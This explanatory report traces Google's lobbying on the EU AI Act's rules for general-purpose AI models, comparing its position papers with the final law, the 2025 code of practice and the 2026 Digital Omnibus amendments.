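Not all of industry wanted what Google wanted, so some of the 84 industry meetings may have worked against Google. The European Digital SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology firms, advised its members not to sign an industry letter opposing the proposed rules for general-purpose AI, because without those rules the duties would fall on smaller firms.

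## What Google asked for on general-purpose AI, and what the law says

Google's meeting records reveal little about what the company wanted from the AI Act, but its position papers are much more specific. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several of them through freedom-of-information requests to the Commission and the Swedish government, and published those from the trilogues in full. The group selected quotations to support its case against Google, but the quotations are precise enough to compare with the final law.

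### From existing laws to crash tests

In May 2020, before the Commission had drafted any AI rules, Google filed 45 pages of comments on the Commission's White Paper, an early outline of possible rules. According to Insurance Journal (2020), Google argued that many existing laws were broad enough to apply to AI and that new rules should only fill specific gaps in them.

The Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI in its 2021 proposal "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The Council's first compromise text introduced the concept in November 2021. In the first half of 2022, France, which then chaired the Council, proposed that developers of general-purpose systems check their own products against lighter rules than those for high-risk systems.

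Google objected in public and in private. At the Politico event it sponsored in April 2022, Marian Croak, the vice-president in charge of its responsible AI work, called for a clearer "balance of responsibility between users, deployers and providers". Corporate Europe Observatory takes this to mean that only companies adapting a model to a high-risk task should have to comply. Google also told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers". In a paper of 11 July 2022, it wrote that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their developers would find the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

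By September 2023, Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models, and Google had adjusted its request. It told national governments that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when someone deploys them for high-risk uses. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google also wanted to limit transparency duties to "deep fakes" (realistic but fake images, audio or video). It called a duty to disclose copyrighted training material "unnecessary and difficult to implement" and objected to reporting the environmental impact of its models.

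In October the negotiators considered a top tier for "very capable foundation models", with regular checks by independent auditors. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft asked lawmakers to regulate only the most capable models. A few days later Google asked lawmakers to reject the tier altogether. It compared the tier to regulating the details of how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car.

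This seems consistent with Google's request a month earlier, in September. Google had appeared to accept rules for the most capable models only when they were put to high-risk use, while the proposed tier would have applied to a model whatever people used it for.

### Regulating the model or the use

Google had a serious argument for exempting general-purpose models from the AI Act's high-risk duties. If a company builds a language model into a tool that ranks job applicants, the tool's fairness depends on the vacancy, who applies and how much recruiters rely on the ranking. The employer knows these things, but the model's developer doesn't. The developer therefore can't check whether its training data represent the applicants, or arrange human oversight in the employer's office. If it had to meet the high-risk duties for every possible use, it would do most of the work for uses that nobody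 plans.

Testing the finished product would also catch faults that the employer introduced when adapting the model, without restricting a harmless email assistant. In a crash test, the tester similarly measures what happens to the dummies and lets the manufacturer decide how to build the car. The Commission had started from much the same idea in 2021, when it chose to regulate uses of AI.

The argument is weaker for faults in the model itself, which deployers can't fix. If thousands of products use the same model, each deployer would have to discover the same fault separately. Some harms can also occur without a high-risk deployer, because a member of the public can misuse an ordinary chatbot.

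The comparison with crash tests also partly supports the tier that Google opposed. Car makers have to show that a car is safe before they sell it, and can't leave that to the driver. Trying to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour is closer to a crash test than to a factory inspection. Google is also often the deployer as well as the developer. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it told the Commission in private meetings that AI was "driving all their products". Google knows as well as anyone how AI is used in those products.

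### Requests and results

The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gave Google little of what it asked for in 2023.

| Issue | Google's request | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on models regardless of use | Only for high-risk uses | Duties for all general-purpose models (Article 53) | Refused |
| Stricter tier for the most capable models | Reject it | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" (Articles 51 and 55) | Refused |
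| Public summary of training content | No duty to disclose copyrighted material | Public summary of all training content (Article 53) | Refused |
| Energy reporting | No reporting of environmental impact | Energy use only, and only to authorities (Annex XI) | Partly granted |
| Disclosure limited to deep fakes | Deep fakes only | Also covers chatbots and AI-generated text (Article 50) | Refused |

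The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the legal text as of July 2026, lists four duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of openly released models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The second duty partly provides the clearer division of responsibility that Croak wanted, because the information should help those companies meet their own duties.

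The stricter tier depends on a model's capabilities. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, regulators presume that a model belongs in the tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Commission can also place other models in the tier. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

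Article 55 does not mention the independent auditors that negotiators were considering in October 2023. Microsoft had asked lawmakers to delete references to independent experts, and the US government had suggested in August that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Lawmakers kept the tier despite Google's objection, but the final version is therefore weaker than the October draft.

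The summary of training content that the law requires is broader in one way than the version Google had opposed, Parliament's text, which covered only copyrighted material. Because it is a summary, an author cannot count on finding a particular book in it.

Google got part of what it wanted on energy. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* requires developers to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption, which they can work out from the computing power they used. They don't have to record water use or other environmental effects, and they give the documentation to authorities on request, so the public may never see it. This could change, as Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* reports that the Commission has asked companies for views on how to measure energy use and on a possible energy and emissions label.

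The transparency rules in the European Commission's *Article 50* cover much more than deep fakes. People must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI system, and developers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This last rule has a large exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

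Google's main success was that the Act does not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk in itself. This is not in the table because it concerns Google's 2022 request. Google avoided the heaviest duties but failed to keep the law from regulating models directly.

### Did technology companies undermine the Act?

*Byte by byte: How Big Tech undermined the AI Act*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory in November 2023, claims that Big Tech "largely succeeded" in preventing much-needed requirements for foundation models. At the time, France, Germany and Italy were reportedly resisting any regulation of these models, and Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting. A month later, negotiators agreed on binding requirements for them.

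Whether the companies weakened the Act also depends on which earlier proposal it is compared with. The final rules are lighter than what Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed in March 2023, but much stricter than the Commission's original proposal, which had no special duties for general-purpose models.

#### The Council's postponement in 2022

The Council agreed in December 2022 that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. The Commission was to study the impact, consult and then adapt the rules in an implementing act, which fills in the details of a law. Corporate Europe Observatory estimated the resulting delay at a year and a half or more and concluded that the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect".

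The Council's plan was similar to what Google wanted. In July, Google had asked the Commission to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk rules, whereas the Council accepted that some of those rules should apply but put off deciding how. The delay gave Google time, but the final Act replaced the Council's plan before it could take effect.

Others lobbied the Council more directly. In an open letter to the Czech government, which took over the Council presidency from France in July, Microsoft said it saw "no need" for a special section on general-purpose AI. In September the US government warned the Czechs in an unofficial paper that the risk-management duties would be burdensome and "in some cases impossible" for developers to meet. BSA, a software industry association that Microsoft founded, organised a letter against the rules, and Allied for Startups signed it. BusinessEurope,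 a large employers' association, also objected. DigitalEurope, to which Google belongs, wanted companies to be free to divide responsibility by contract.

The American paper resembles Google's July paper quite closely. The US government may have borrowed the argument from the industry, as Corporate Europe Observatory implies, but Microsoft was making the same point, so the resemblance is weak evidence of Google's influence in particular.

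According to the minutes of a Council meeting on 17 May 2022, several governments already wanted general-purpose AI to "not be covered by the regulation" two months before Google's paper, although Google could have spoken to them earlier. Governments may also have wanted to wait for an estimate of the costs before extending the law to a new kind of product.

#### Parliament's move to tiers in 2023

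Parliament's text of June 2023 dropped the high-risk label that Benifei and Tudorache had proposed in March and instead set separate duties for foundation models. Developers would have to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate content would have further duties on transparency and copyright.

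Google had opposed a high-risk label since 2022, and it met MEPs four times in March. What it told them is unknown, because MEPs' meeting notes aren't available through freedom-of-information requests. Other companies' lobbying is better documented. Microsoft told the Commission in March to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT.

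The party groups' amendments from June 2022, nine months before the March meetings, suggest another explanation. The liberal Renew group wanted the original developer to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The centre-right European People's Party added risk management, data governance and transparency. The right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists wanted no duties for general-purpose systems as such, while the Greens and the Left wanted to classify any system without a fixed use as high-risk. Duties short of the high-risk label are a natural compromise between these positions.

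Google may have helped shape the amendments, since Croak had spoken two months earlier at an event in which Axel Voss of the European People's Party took part. But his group proposed data-governance and transparency duties that Google would soon call difficult or impossible to meet, so if Google did influence the group, it got only part of what it wanted.

Parliament's text also put duties on the model itself, whatever its use. Throughout the autumn, Google tried to remove or narrow these duties. Civil society groups were also unhappy with the text. Sarah Chander of the digital rights network EDRi said it covered such systems only "to a limited extent".

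#### European governments and their own AI companies

The strongest pressure in the last weeks came from European governments that had their own AI companies to protect. Corporate Europe Observatory says France had pinned its hopes on Mistral AI, a start-up that raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, wrote that Parliament's rules would effectively ban European large language models. He also helped start an open letter from 150 European companies. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had recently raised $500 million, and the economics minister, Robert Habeck, argued that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home.

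Google had some connections to this campaign. Mistral's founders came from Google and Meta, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had invested in Mistral. But Mistral wanted to compete with Google, and France had its own good reasons to support Mistral. Google would have benefited from a French victory even if it had done nothing to help. The three governments did not get what they wanted either, since the Act kept both the general duties and the stricter tier.

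Corporate Europe Observatory has a better case on high-risk systems. In October 2023 the negotiators agreed in principle to let companies assess for themselves whether a system in a high-risk area posed a significant risk. Parliament's own legal service had warned that this gave producers wide discretion. However, the article's evidence of lobbying on this point comes from Uber, Snap, Spotify and Microsoft, and it quotes no such request from Google.

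### The code of practice and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). Developers can rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Google announced on 30 July that it would sign the code, joining Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Google commits to EU AI Code amid compliance concerns*. *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Meta was then the only large American technology company to have refused.

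Google signed the code but wrote that it and the Act risked slowing AI development in Europe. Google singled out departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets. The complaint about copyright continues a dispute from the trilogues. Signing doesn't show that Google was satisfied with the code, because a developer that doesn't sign must convince the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

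In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The law has been in force since 27 July.

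The Omnibus mainly gives companies more time on high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists late technical standards and a heavier burden on companies than expected among the official reasons. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and considers the Act's high-risk rules excessive.

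The Omnibus left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. The Commission's updated text marks no changes to Articles 51 and 53. The rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). If lawmakers had regulated the most capable models only in high-risk uses, as Google requested in September 2023, the Omnibus's postponement of the high-risk rules would probably have delayed those duties until at least December 2027.

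Google's supervision has changed, however. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. National authorities keep some areas, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions. For a chatbot that runs on its own model, Google will mostly deal with one regulator in Brussels instead of one in each country. That is convenient for Google, but the Brussels regulator already has the model's technical documentation.

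The Commission's wider package also proposes changes to EU data protection and privacy laws. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating those changes when the AI part took effect. The Omnibus itself gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August.
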